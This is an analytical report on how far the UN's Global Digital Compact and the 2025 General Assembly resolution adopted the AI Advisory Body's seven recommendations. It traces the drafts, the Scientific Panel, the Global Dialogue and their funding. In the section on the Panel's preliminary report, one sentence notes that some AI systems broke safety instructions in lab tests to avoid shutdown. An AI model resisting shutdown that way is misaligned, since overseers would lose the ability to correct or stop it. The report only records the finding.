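# How far the Global Digital Compact adopted the UN advisory body's "Governing AI for Humanity" proposals

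## What the advisory body proposed and how states took it up

The Global Digital Compact ("the Compact") is an agreement on digital technology, with a chapter on artificial intelligence (AI), that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and is annexed to a resolution of the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. A few days earlier, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, had published its own plan for governing AI internationally, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Several of the plan's seven recommendations closely resemble passages of the Compact. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution ("the 2025 resolution") to set up two bodies that states had agreed on in the Compact: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel") and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance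 ("the Dialogue").

Much of the Compact's AI chapter existed in draft months before the advisory body's final report came out, so it is difficult to read the chapter as a response to that report.

### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI ("the Advisory Body") for twelve months from 26 October 2023. By the UN's count, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. The members included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, was also a member, and his office housed the Advisory Body's small secretariat.

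The terms of reference called for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, would analyze options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could go as far as making detailed recommendations for "a new international agency for the governance of artificial intelligence". The advisory body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect the prerogatives of governments and industry, so it had less freedom than the mention of an agency suggests.

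Members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, so its final report does not commit their employers or governments, and it binds no state. The Advisory Body describes the report as a majority consensus, so no member has to endorse every point. Secretary-General Guterres backed all seven recommendations in his message for the launch, which the UN published as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, but he can only urge states, which decide whether to act on them.

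The group's argument for a larger UN role relies heavily on one count. It took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit, and checked which countries were party to each. More than half of the UN's members, 118 of 193, were party to none. They include 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the UN's group of Western European and other states. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, but no other country could have been, since one of the initiatives belongs to the G7. The sample also leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

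The Advisory Body recommended:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to report every year on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and other stakeholders.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and to look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network of training centers that share expertise, data and compute (the computing power for training, adapting and running AI models).
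5. A Global Fund for AI, to give countries with little AI capacity a minimum of skills, compute, data and models.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles and standards for training data.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six.

### The agency it did not recommend

Nothing on that list would have power over a government or a company. The Advisory Body discussed an agency that would, but decided against it for the time being. It wrote that nobody in its consultations had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organization. It wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

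They also thought the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, fits AI badly. The agency deals with specific materials and well-defined processes, largely under state control, whereas AI has a very wide range of uses and companies as well as states hold its most powerful forms. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

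The calculation could change with the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". The members recognised that AI is fast and opaque, so a response that begins only once a threat has appeared may come too late. They therefore proposed relying on regular scientific assessments and policy dialogue for warning. This approach depends heavily on two modest bodies, and states were already rewriting the terms of both.

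### The Compact's drafts

The Advisory Body published its interim report in December 2023, which set out principles for international AI governance and the functions it might need. Its members presented the report to UN member states on 12 January 2024 and gave an update on 25 March. The UN's zero draft of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the starting text for negotiations, is dated 1 April.

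That draft came more than five months before the final report and already contained versions of four of its seven proposals: a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, a global fund and a new office in the Secretariat, although the office was to cover digital technology in general. It matched the other three only loosely, with a call on standards bodies to harmonize AI standards, a commitment to more capacity-building, and a chapter on data governance that had no separate framework for AI training data.

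The negotiations cut back the four proposals. The table tracks them through the UN's second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) and the adopted text.

| | Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | Second revision, 26 June 2024 | Third revision, 11 July 2024 | Adopted text, 22 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, early warning if necessary | Annual reports | No reporting schedule | No reporting schedule |
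| Dialogue | Annual, with experts from inside and outside government | Annual, for member states, with input from others | Governments and all relevant stakeholders, no set frequency | Governments and all relevant stakeholders, no set frequency |
| Fund | Global fund with a $100 million target at launch in 2025 | Global fund, no sum | No fund; Secretary-General to develop financing options | No fund; Secretary-General to develop financing options |
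| Office | Assembly to establish an office, on the basis of a proposal | Commitment to establish a "lean office" | Request for a proposal | Request for a proposal |

By July the wording on the panel was nearly final. It differs from the adopted chapter, copied in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, in little more than the order of the adjectives. The drafters also grew more cautious about the UN's role in AI governance, calling it "central" in April, "critical" in June and "important" in July. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* records that an intermediate draft had replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group", and that the June text restored the dialogue.

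On 26 June the draft Compact still contained a request for the Secretary-General to establish the fund, but the request was gone by 11 July. The Advisory Body nevertheless recommended a fund in its final report. Because that report did not appear until September, states' objections, whatever they were, could not have been a response to it.

The UN circulated the July text under a silence procedure, in which a draft is considered agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Delegations objected, according to ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), a letter from civil society groups. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, says more than ten states broke silence before the September summit. At the summit's opening, Russia, joined by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, tried to amend the Pact for the Future, the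 resolution to which the Compact is annexed. The amendment would have added a paragraph against UN intervention in states' internal affairs. States adopted the Pact with the Compact attached. The advisory body's report was only a few days old and had little chance of reshaping such a contested text.

The Advisory Body may still have influenced the Compact earlier, through its interim report and its briefings. The Compact's early drafts could also have influenced the Advisory Body, since they were public while its members were writing.

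### From a paragraph to two bodies

In paragraph 56 of the Compact, states committed to establish the Panel and initiate the Dialogue, but this did not create either one. In paragraph 57, they asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats as co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to run the negotiation and draft its text. The negotiation was to settle the terms of both bodies, which would then go back to the Assembly for a decision.

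In November 2024 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, gave the task to Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* starts with a consultation on 17 January 2025. A zero draft followed on 19 March, then four revisions between 15 May and 17 July.

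States disagreed about who would choose the scientists. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a separate appointment committee would have picked them under revision 1, with half its members nominated by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General. The UN's revision 2 removed the committee and had the Secretary-General recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organization, called that revision a "clear regression" because it made appointments more state-centered and gave stakeholders a smaller role in the Dialogue.

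The Dialogue's purpose was unsettled for longer. The UN's revision 3 provided for a separate resolution on AI governance after the first two meetings. The UN's revision 4 (2025) replaced this with a negotiated declaration, and the final text provides only for a round of consultations toward "common understandings". The Group of 77 (2025), the main bloc of developing countries, which spoke jointly with China, told the Assembly that it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". It joined the consensus even though the final provision was weaker than either draft.

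The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft on 18 August 2025. The UN's record of the draft, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists no state as its sponsor. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August. No state insisted on a vote, but that does not show that every state was enthusiastic. The resolution has legal effect inside the UN because the Assembly can create UN bodies by its own decision, but it cannot oblige governments to act on what those bodies tell them.

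### The non-military limit and the review clause

The Panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI, a limit that became tighter as the resolution was drafted in summer 2025. Revision 2 (4 June) used the words "in the non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. Revision 3 (24 June) applied them to the new resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. Revision 4 (17 July) extended them to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which "are limited to the non-military domain". The General Assembly's final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps that version.

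The last change, from revision 3 to revision 4, matters most because it turned a description of a document's subject into a restriction on what forty scientists may study. The sentence is in the preamble, which guides how a resolution is read but does not itself give orders. Still, "limited" is hard to read in more than one way.

The Advisory Body had itself proposed a civilian focus, but only for its AI office, and this was less strict than limiting the office to civilian uses. It intended the policy dialogue to be broader, and a footnote in its report suggests that the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs could contribute on the regulation of AI in military systems. The members also observed that civilian and military uses are easy to separate in aviation and shipping but not in general-purpose AI. Global Partners Digital raised the same difficulty during the talks, warning that the limit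 could exclude many dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses). The 2025 resolution has no rule for such systems, so the Panel and the Dialogue will have to decide case by case which ones they can consider.

The review clause also changed. The March 2025 draft, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, provided for a review of both bodies at the high-level review of the Compact in the Assembly's eighty-second session ("the 2027 review"). In revision 2, the bodies "shall be reviewed" there. From revision 3 onward, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference", which made the review optional and changed the question to whether the terms should continue at all. The resolution sets no end date for either body and does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision in 2027. At the adoption, the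 Group of 77 named continuity among its priorities.

### Adopted, diluted or dropped

Comparing texts can show how much of each recommendation UN decisions had put in place by December 2026. It cannot prove that states took the Advisory Body's advice, because versions of four proposals were in the drafts before the body formally recommended them.

A recommendation counts as adopted if a UN decision created the proposed body with its main functions. Encouraging words in the Compact are not enough. A recommendation counts as diluted if its function survives with a narrower mandate, less money or no body of its own, and as dropped if no UN decision took it up.

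## The scientific panel and the office meant to support it

Of the Advisory Body's seven proposals, states followed the one for a scientific panel most closely. In paragraph 56(a) of the Compact, they committed to a multidisciplinary panel with balanced geographic representation to assess the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI. They left open how often it would report, how many members it would have and who would choose them. The General Assembly settled those points in the first three paragraphs of its 2025 resolution. The table compares the resolution's terms with the Advisory Body's suggestions.

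| | Advisory Body, September 2024 | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Regular survey | Annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, noting where scientists agree and where more research is needed | One annual summary report on opportunities, risks and impacts |
| AI for development | Research digest every quarter | No separate product |
| New risks and gaps in governance | Ad hoc reports | Thematic briefs, if the Panel thinks them necessary |
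| Members | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| Selection | Nominations by states and by candidates themselves | Open call, list from the Secretary-General, appointment by the Assembly |
| Duration | Three to five years at first | Three-year terms for members, no end date for the Panel |

### Whether briefs can replace the ad hoc reports

The changes to the annual report are small. The zero draft of March 2025 listed "capabilities" among the Panel's subjects, and later drafts did not, but the Panel has written about capabilities anyway. The resolution limits the Panel to synthesizing and analyzing existing research. This is close to what the Advisory Body wanted, which was a panel that would collect and explain research but need not conduct its own.

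The loss of the quarterly digests matters because they would have given poorer countries regular material on uses of AI in fields such as health and farming. The ad hoc reports matter more because the Advisory Body was relying on scientific assessments to identify new dangers.

Thematic briefs could do much of that work. The Panel can write them without permission and chooses its own subjects. However, the resolution provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean chapters of the report rather than separate papers. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reads the phrase broadly, treating briefs as an addition to the annual report.

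Even on that reading, the Panel could go a whole year without issuing a brief, whereas the Advisory Body's proposed mandate included reports covering both new risks and significant governance gaps. The Panel's work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so a brief can show that no rule covers a particular risk but cannot recommend one. Briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke (2026), in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries' bloc.

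In July 2026 the Panel named some subjects for its briefs but gave no dates: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in areas such as courts, space and financial markets. It says it will write on pressing issues as they arise, but the subjects it named are mostly long-running, which makes the briefs more like the dropped digests than a warning system.

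### How the selection rules changed

States rewrote the rules for choosing members several times. The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced with its own comments (ICC, 2025), would have split the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed an expert committee of twenty to direct the work, and the General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of forty to contribute to it, with equal seats for each regional group.

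Revision 1 merged the two into one panel of forty and added a "Plenary on AI". According to CADE, the Plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly that met twice a year, discussed the Panel's work and elected the states' half of the appointment committee. Revision 2 dropped both the Plenary and the committee and introduced the open call. The final text retains a small part of the Plenary's role by allowing the co-chairs to update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

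The zero draft requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, but the UN's revision 2 only "encourages" it. Revision 3 makes disclosure compulsory again, both at nomination and throughout a member's term, which the final text keeps. The final text requires donors' contributions to the Panel to be made public, but not these disclosures.

Revision 3 also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. Revision 4 applied that limit to affiliation instead and deleted a reference to nominations by member states. The final text applies the limit to both nationality and affiliation, and says the Secretary-General is to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. Revisions 2 and 3 had mentioned other nominations in the same phrase, but the final text does not, so governments gained a little influence in the last round.

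There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to AP (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's own digital office reviewed them. The forty people selected come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The affiliation limit prevents any one company from having more than two members, but it does not limit the number from the industry as a whole. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company.

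### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed all forty panel members on 12 February 2026, for terms ending on 11 February 2029. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States opposed, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia.

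The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and told the organization to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP also quotes the US argument that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". This is a weak objection to the Panel, which cannot dictate anything and is not even allowed to recommend a policy. The US delegation's complaint that the selection was not transparent is harder to dismiss, because three UN bodies had screened the candidates and governments received a finished list.

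Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, alleging that he has close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Without published disclosures, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the alleged links amount to a conflict of interest.

The American position had hardened, at least in public, since August 2025, when the Assembly created the Panel without a vote. The United States chose not to force a vote on the AI text, although at the same meeting it forced one on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

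### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and met in person in Madrid in April. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Their election meets the rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

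The members had about three months and held more than sixty online meetings before they released the preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva. It covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
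- management, governance and reliability.

Its main warning is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Panel also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

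Much of the report concerns the concentration of AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. AI serves most languages poorly or not at all. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, one machine translation rendered intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides.

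The Panel is more cautious about jobs. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members take this difference as a sign that institutions shape the outcome, and they decline to draw a general conclusion about the labor market. They are similarly unsure how far AI increases the risk of biological attacks by non-state groups. They left out the military side of that question, citing the resolution's restriction to non-military matters.

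In places the report comes close to prescribing policy. It assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks among AI developers, governments and scientists. The wording is mild, but whether the UN should have that role is a political question, and the United States voted no on it.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was not yet the full annual report. According to the Panel's page for the publication, the next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely before then.

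### Scientific credibility and government ownership

Governments could have had much more control over the Panel. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, they help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. The argument is that governments are more likely to act on findings they have already accepted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, proposed a similar role for governments in AI. Its advisory council could change the wording of a report by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final version "to encourage political buy-in".

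States split over government influence on the Panel, largely along North–South lines. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose guiding role and more say in nominations, while developed countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

The IPCC's assessments take six or seven years, partly because the drafts go through so much review, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. That pace would be too slow to be useful for AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months.

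Choosing the Panel's members gives governments less control than editing its reports would. The Assembly accepted the Secretary-General's entire list, so no government removed a scientist it disliked, although two tried to register a protest. Members are formally UN "experts on mission", who promise not to take instructions from any government. The resolution has no procedure for states to amend or approve a report, and the Panel says it had full discretion over what went into this one.

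Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) are less reassured in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, although Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. They think it is unclear whether states can filter the Panel's output, but the resolution gives states no formal means of doing so. The paper's other criticisms are better founded. The Panel's report contains no declarations of members' interests and doesn't explain how the Panel chose its priorities or what it counts as consensus. It presents "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, much as the Advisory Body's report did. Readers therefore cannot tell which findings the forty members disagreed about, although the Panel describes recording disagreement as part of its job.

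Tucker and colleagues also object that the report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not accuse anyone of bad faith. The report does repeatedly cite the *International AI Safety Report*, on which Bengio is the first-named author. Citing it is reasonable, since the Advisory Body had recommended that the Panel build on an earlier edition, but relying on it is also a good reason for the Panel to explain how it selects evidence.

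These gaps come partly from the resolution. According to Oweke, states could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text that left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. At the February vote, the United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The Panel can do that without going back to the Assembly, and it would address more of the criticism than changing who appoints the members.

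Governments' sense of ownership of the Panel is a more difficult problem. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, rejects the Panel, and the Panel cannot make companies share what they know. A larger role for governments might not have helped, because it would have given the United States a say over the text.

### A digital office instead of an AI office

In Recommendation 7, the Advisory Body proposed a small AI office that would report to the Secretary-General, and described it as the "glue" for its other six proposals. The office would also deal with companies, universities and civil society, advise the Secretary-General on AI and coordinate the UN's many agencies. Some of its staff would come on loan from bodies such as ITU and UNESCO.

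In paragraph 72 of the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General to propose an office with a broader role than the advisory body had recommended. It would build on the office of his technology envoy and help coordinate digital work across the UN. The General Assembly approved the plan in December 2024, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced the envoy's office on 1 January 2025. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, became its head, with the rank of under-secretary-general.

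AI is only part of this office's work, because the office has to follow up the whole Compact, which also covers areas such as internet access and data governance. The coordinating function that the Advisory Body wanted has survived, but there is no office dedicated to AI to perform it, so recommendation 7 counts as diluted.

States were also reluctant to put the new office in charge of the Panel. The zero draft of the 2025 resolution named the office, ITU and UNESCO as sources of secretariat support. All three names were gone by revision 2. Revision 3 added a reference to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on AI. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money, and that governments wanted them to give the Panel administrative help but no advice on substance.

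The digital office ended up supporting the Panel anyway. Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and the Panel's report credits eight of the office's staff: three for coordination and support, two for fundraising and logistics, and three for communications. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN, including ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. In practice, this is close to the small team with borrowed staff that the Advisory Body had imagined.

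As a safeguard, the three drafters answer to the Panel on the content of its reports and to their university on administrative matters, so the digital office does not direct what they write. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because the office has its own policy aims.

### What "existing resources" means

Under paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Secretary-General must provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budget language, this means the Assembly provides no new money for the task, so the Secretary-General has to take staff and funds from other work. The Advisory Body had itself wanted the AI office to draw on existing resources first, but states made those resources the limit.

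Paragraph 11 encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to make up the difference with voluntary contributions. The four donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder financed by the founder of eBay. The secretariat says in the preliminary report that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Existing resources were therefore not enough even for a first report that took three months.

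The resolution requires these contributions to be public, a condition that first appeared in revision 3. The Panel's report names the donors, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it does not give the amounts, any conditions attached to the money, or the split between cash and in-kind support. They call for pooled funding so that no government's money can be linked to a particular piece of work. They also find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. They stress that none of this is evidence that donors have influenced the Panel.

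A shortage of money could limit the Panel even if no donor interferes. The annual report is compulsory and has a deadline, so the unpaid members and small staff will put it first. The thematic briefs are optional, so they are the easiest work to postpone when money is short, but they are also the Panel's only way to report on a new risk between annual reports.

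## The policy dialogue and the standards exchange

The Advisory Body's plan for early warning had two parts, the Panel and a regular meeting where governments could tell each other about AI incidents that had overwhelmed them. States created the meeting but did not make sharing such incidents part of its mandate.

### What states kept of recommendation 2

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted one of the dialogue's two yearly meetings to focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each meeting, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. Participants would use the dialogue to share good practice, reach common understandings on how developers and users implement governance measures, share information about serious incidents, and discuss the Panel's reports. The body's members did not want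 the dialogue to govern every aspect of AI, which they called "impossible and undesirable".

In paragraph 56(b) of the Compact, states agreed on little more than who would take part and that the dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings. They settled the rest in paragraphs 4 to 8 of the 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its program includes a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's annual report and discussions on seven topics:

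- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, especially in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Almost any civilian question about AI fits somewhere on this list, but states also gave the discussions the overall aim of helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and of closing digital divides. The Advisory Body had proposed a separate annual meeting on risks, whereas the resolution includes them in the same two days as all the other topics.

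### The missing incident reports

The Advisory Body proposed voluntary sharing of AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". It also suggested workshops on how serious an incident should be before anyone has to track or report it. Neither the Compact's AI chapter nor the 2025 resolution mentions AI incidents.

A government can still describe an incident at the Dialogue, because the resolution allows participants to share "lessons learned". But states have not agreed on what counts as an incident or how to report one, and nobody is responsible for collecting reports. Even two meetings a year would have been too infrequent for responding to an emergency, but they would have helped governments compare cases afterwards and know whom to call the next time.

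Smaller groups have gone further. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, told the Dialogue's organizers that its own resources already cover AI incidents. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June 2026 and that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. These efforts leave out most of the countries the Advisory Body was worried about.

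Interest in a wider system has grown since states adopted the resolution. At a high-level Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Security Council has only fifteen members, although the UN also has a forum for all 193 member states.

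### Why a co-chairs' summary binds nobody

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary of the discussion. The resolution does not provide for states to negotiate, amend or adopt the summary. This makes it easy to produce, because the co-chairs can describe a dispute without settling it, but nobody can hold a state to what it contains.

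The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue have a harder job, because paragraph 8 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the 2027 review and "further discussions". Governments have to agree to it, so it would carry more weight than a summary, but it would still be a political text. The resolution does not specify the text's form or what happens if the consultations fail.

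The Advisory Body had also asked for "common understandings", but on the more practical question of how public and private developers and users would apply governance measures. Under the Compact, states only have to agree on which areas matter most, which is closer to setting an agenda.

### The launch and the Geneva meeting

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, at an informal meeting during the General Assembly's high-level week. The Group of 77 and China welcomed it as a "key milestone". The United States had spoken against the effort at a Security Council debate the day before, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts.

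The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's members took part. Such a high turnout left little time for an exchange of views, since five-minute speeches from 163 delegations would have filled more than thirteen hours.

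Before the meeting, the organizers held six months of consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members are developing countries, which probably explains much of the difference. The ranking matters for 2027 because governments alone will decide the priority areas, although the co-chairs must consider other contributions.

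The program combined the seven topics into four themes: AI's opportunities and wider implications, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. At the opening, UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons and urged that all AI data centers run on renewable energy by 2030. The weapons appeal went beyond the Dialogue's non-military mandate.

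In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the meeting as an important start but found few opportunities to engage governments directly. They also thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and they asked for help with visas for participants from developing countries. The Advisory Body had suggested holding some meetings in the global South, but states chose Geneva and New York. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that this choice could create financial, travel and visa barriers.

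### What the co-chairs found

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
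- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments are likely to oppose these points, which do not commit them to any particular policy. The coalitions had asked the co-chairs to support a precautionary approach and to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, but the four areas include neither request.

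The point about human rights also shows how much a summary depends on who writes it. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the written statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, while those of the European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so a government can deliver a bloc's statement that omits human rights and still support them in its own. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, and also of opposition, particularly as states had accepted human rights as one of the seven topics.

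The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). This disagreement is significant because governments have to agree on priorities in 2027.

### What states want from a UN forum

The United States rejects the idea of global AI governance altogether. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told a UN debate in September 2025 that his government rejects efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control", according to Axios (2025). At a summit in New Delhi the following February, he criticized the Dialogue by name, saying that it and similar forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". In the same speech, he warned against international efforts that are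 "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The charge that such efforts are symbolic has more force against the Dialogue than the charge about self-determination, because the Dialogue cannot make rules.

The US government still sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to Geneva. The adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The US also supports international cooperation when it can choose the participants. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. El Salvador joined Pax Silica as a result of that summit, shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, so a country can work both with Washington and through the UN.

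China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, with a focus on capacity-building. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, also argued in Geneva that countries have a right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). This looks like a response to the American campaign to export complete packages of AI technology, which Kratsios had also presented as a route to sovereignty.

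China supports the UN but is also building an organization of its own. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Participants in a forum summarized by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the organization as more about optics than clear commitments.

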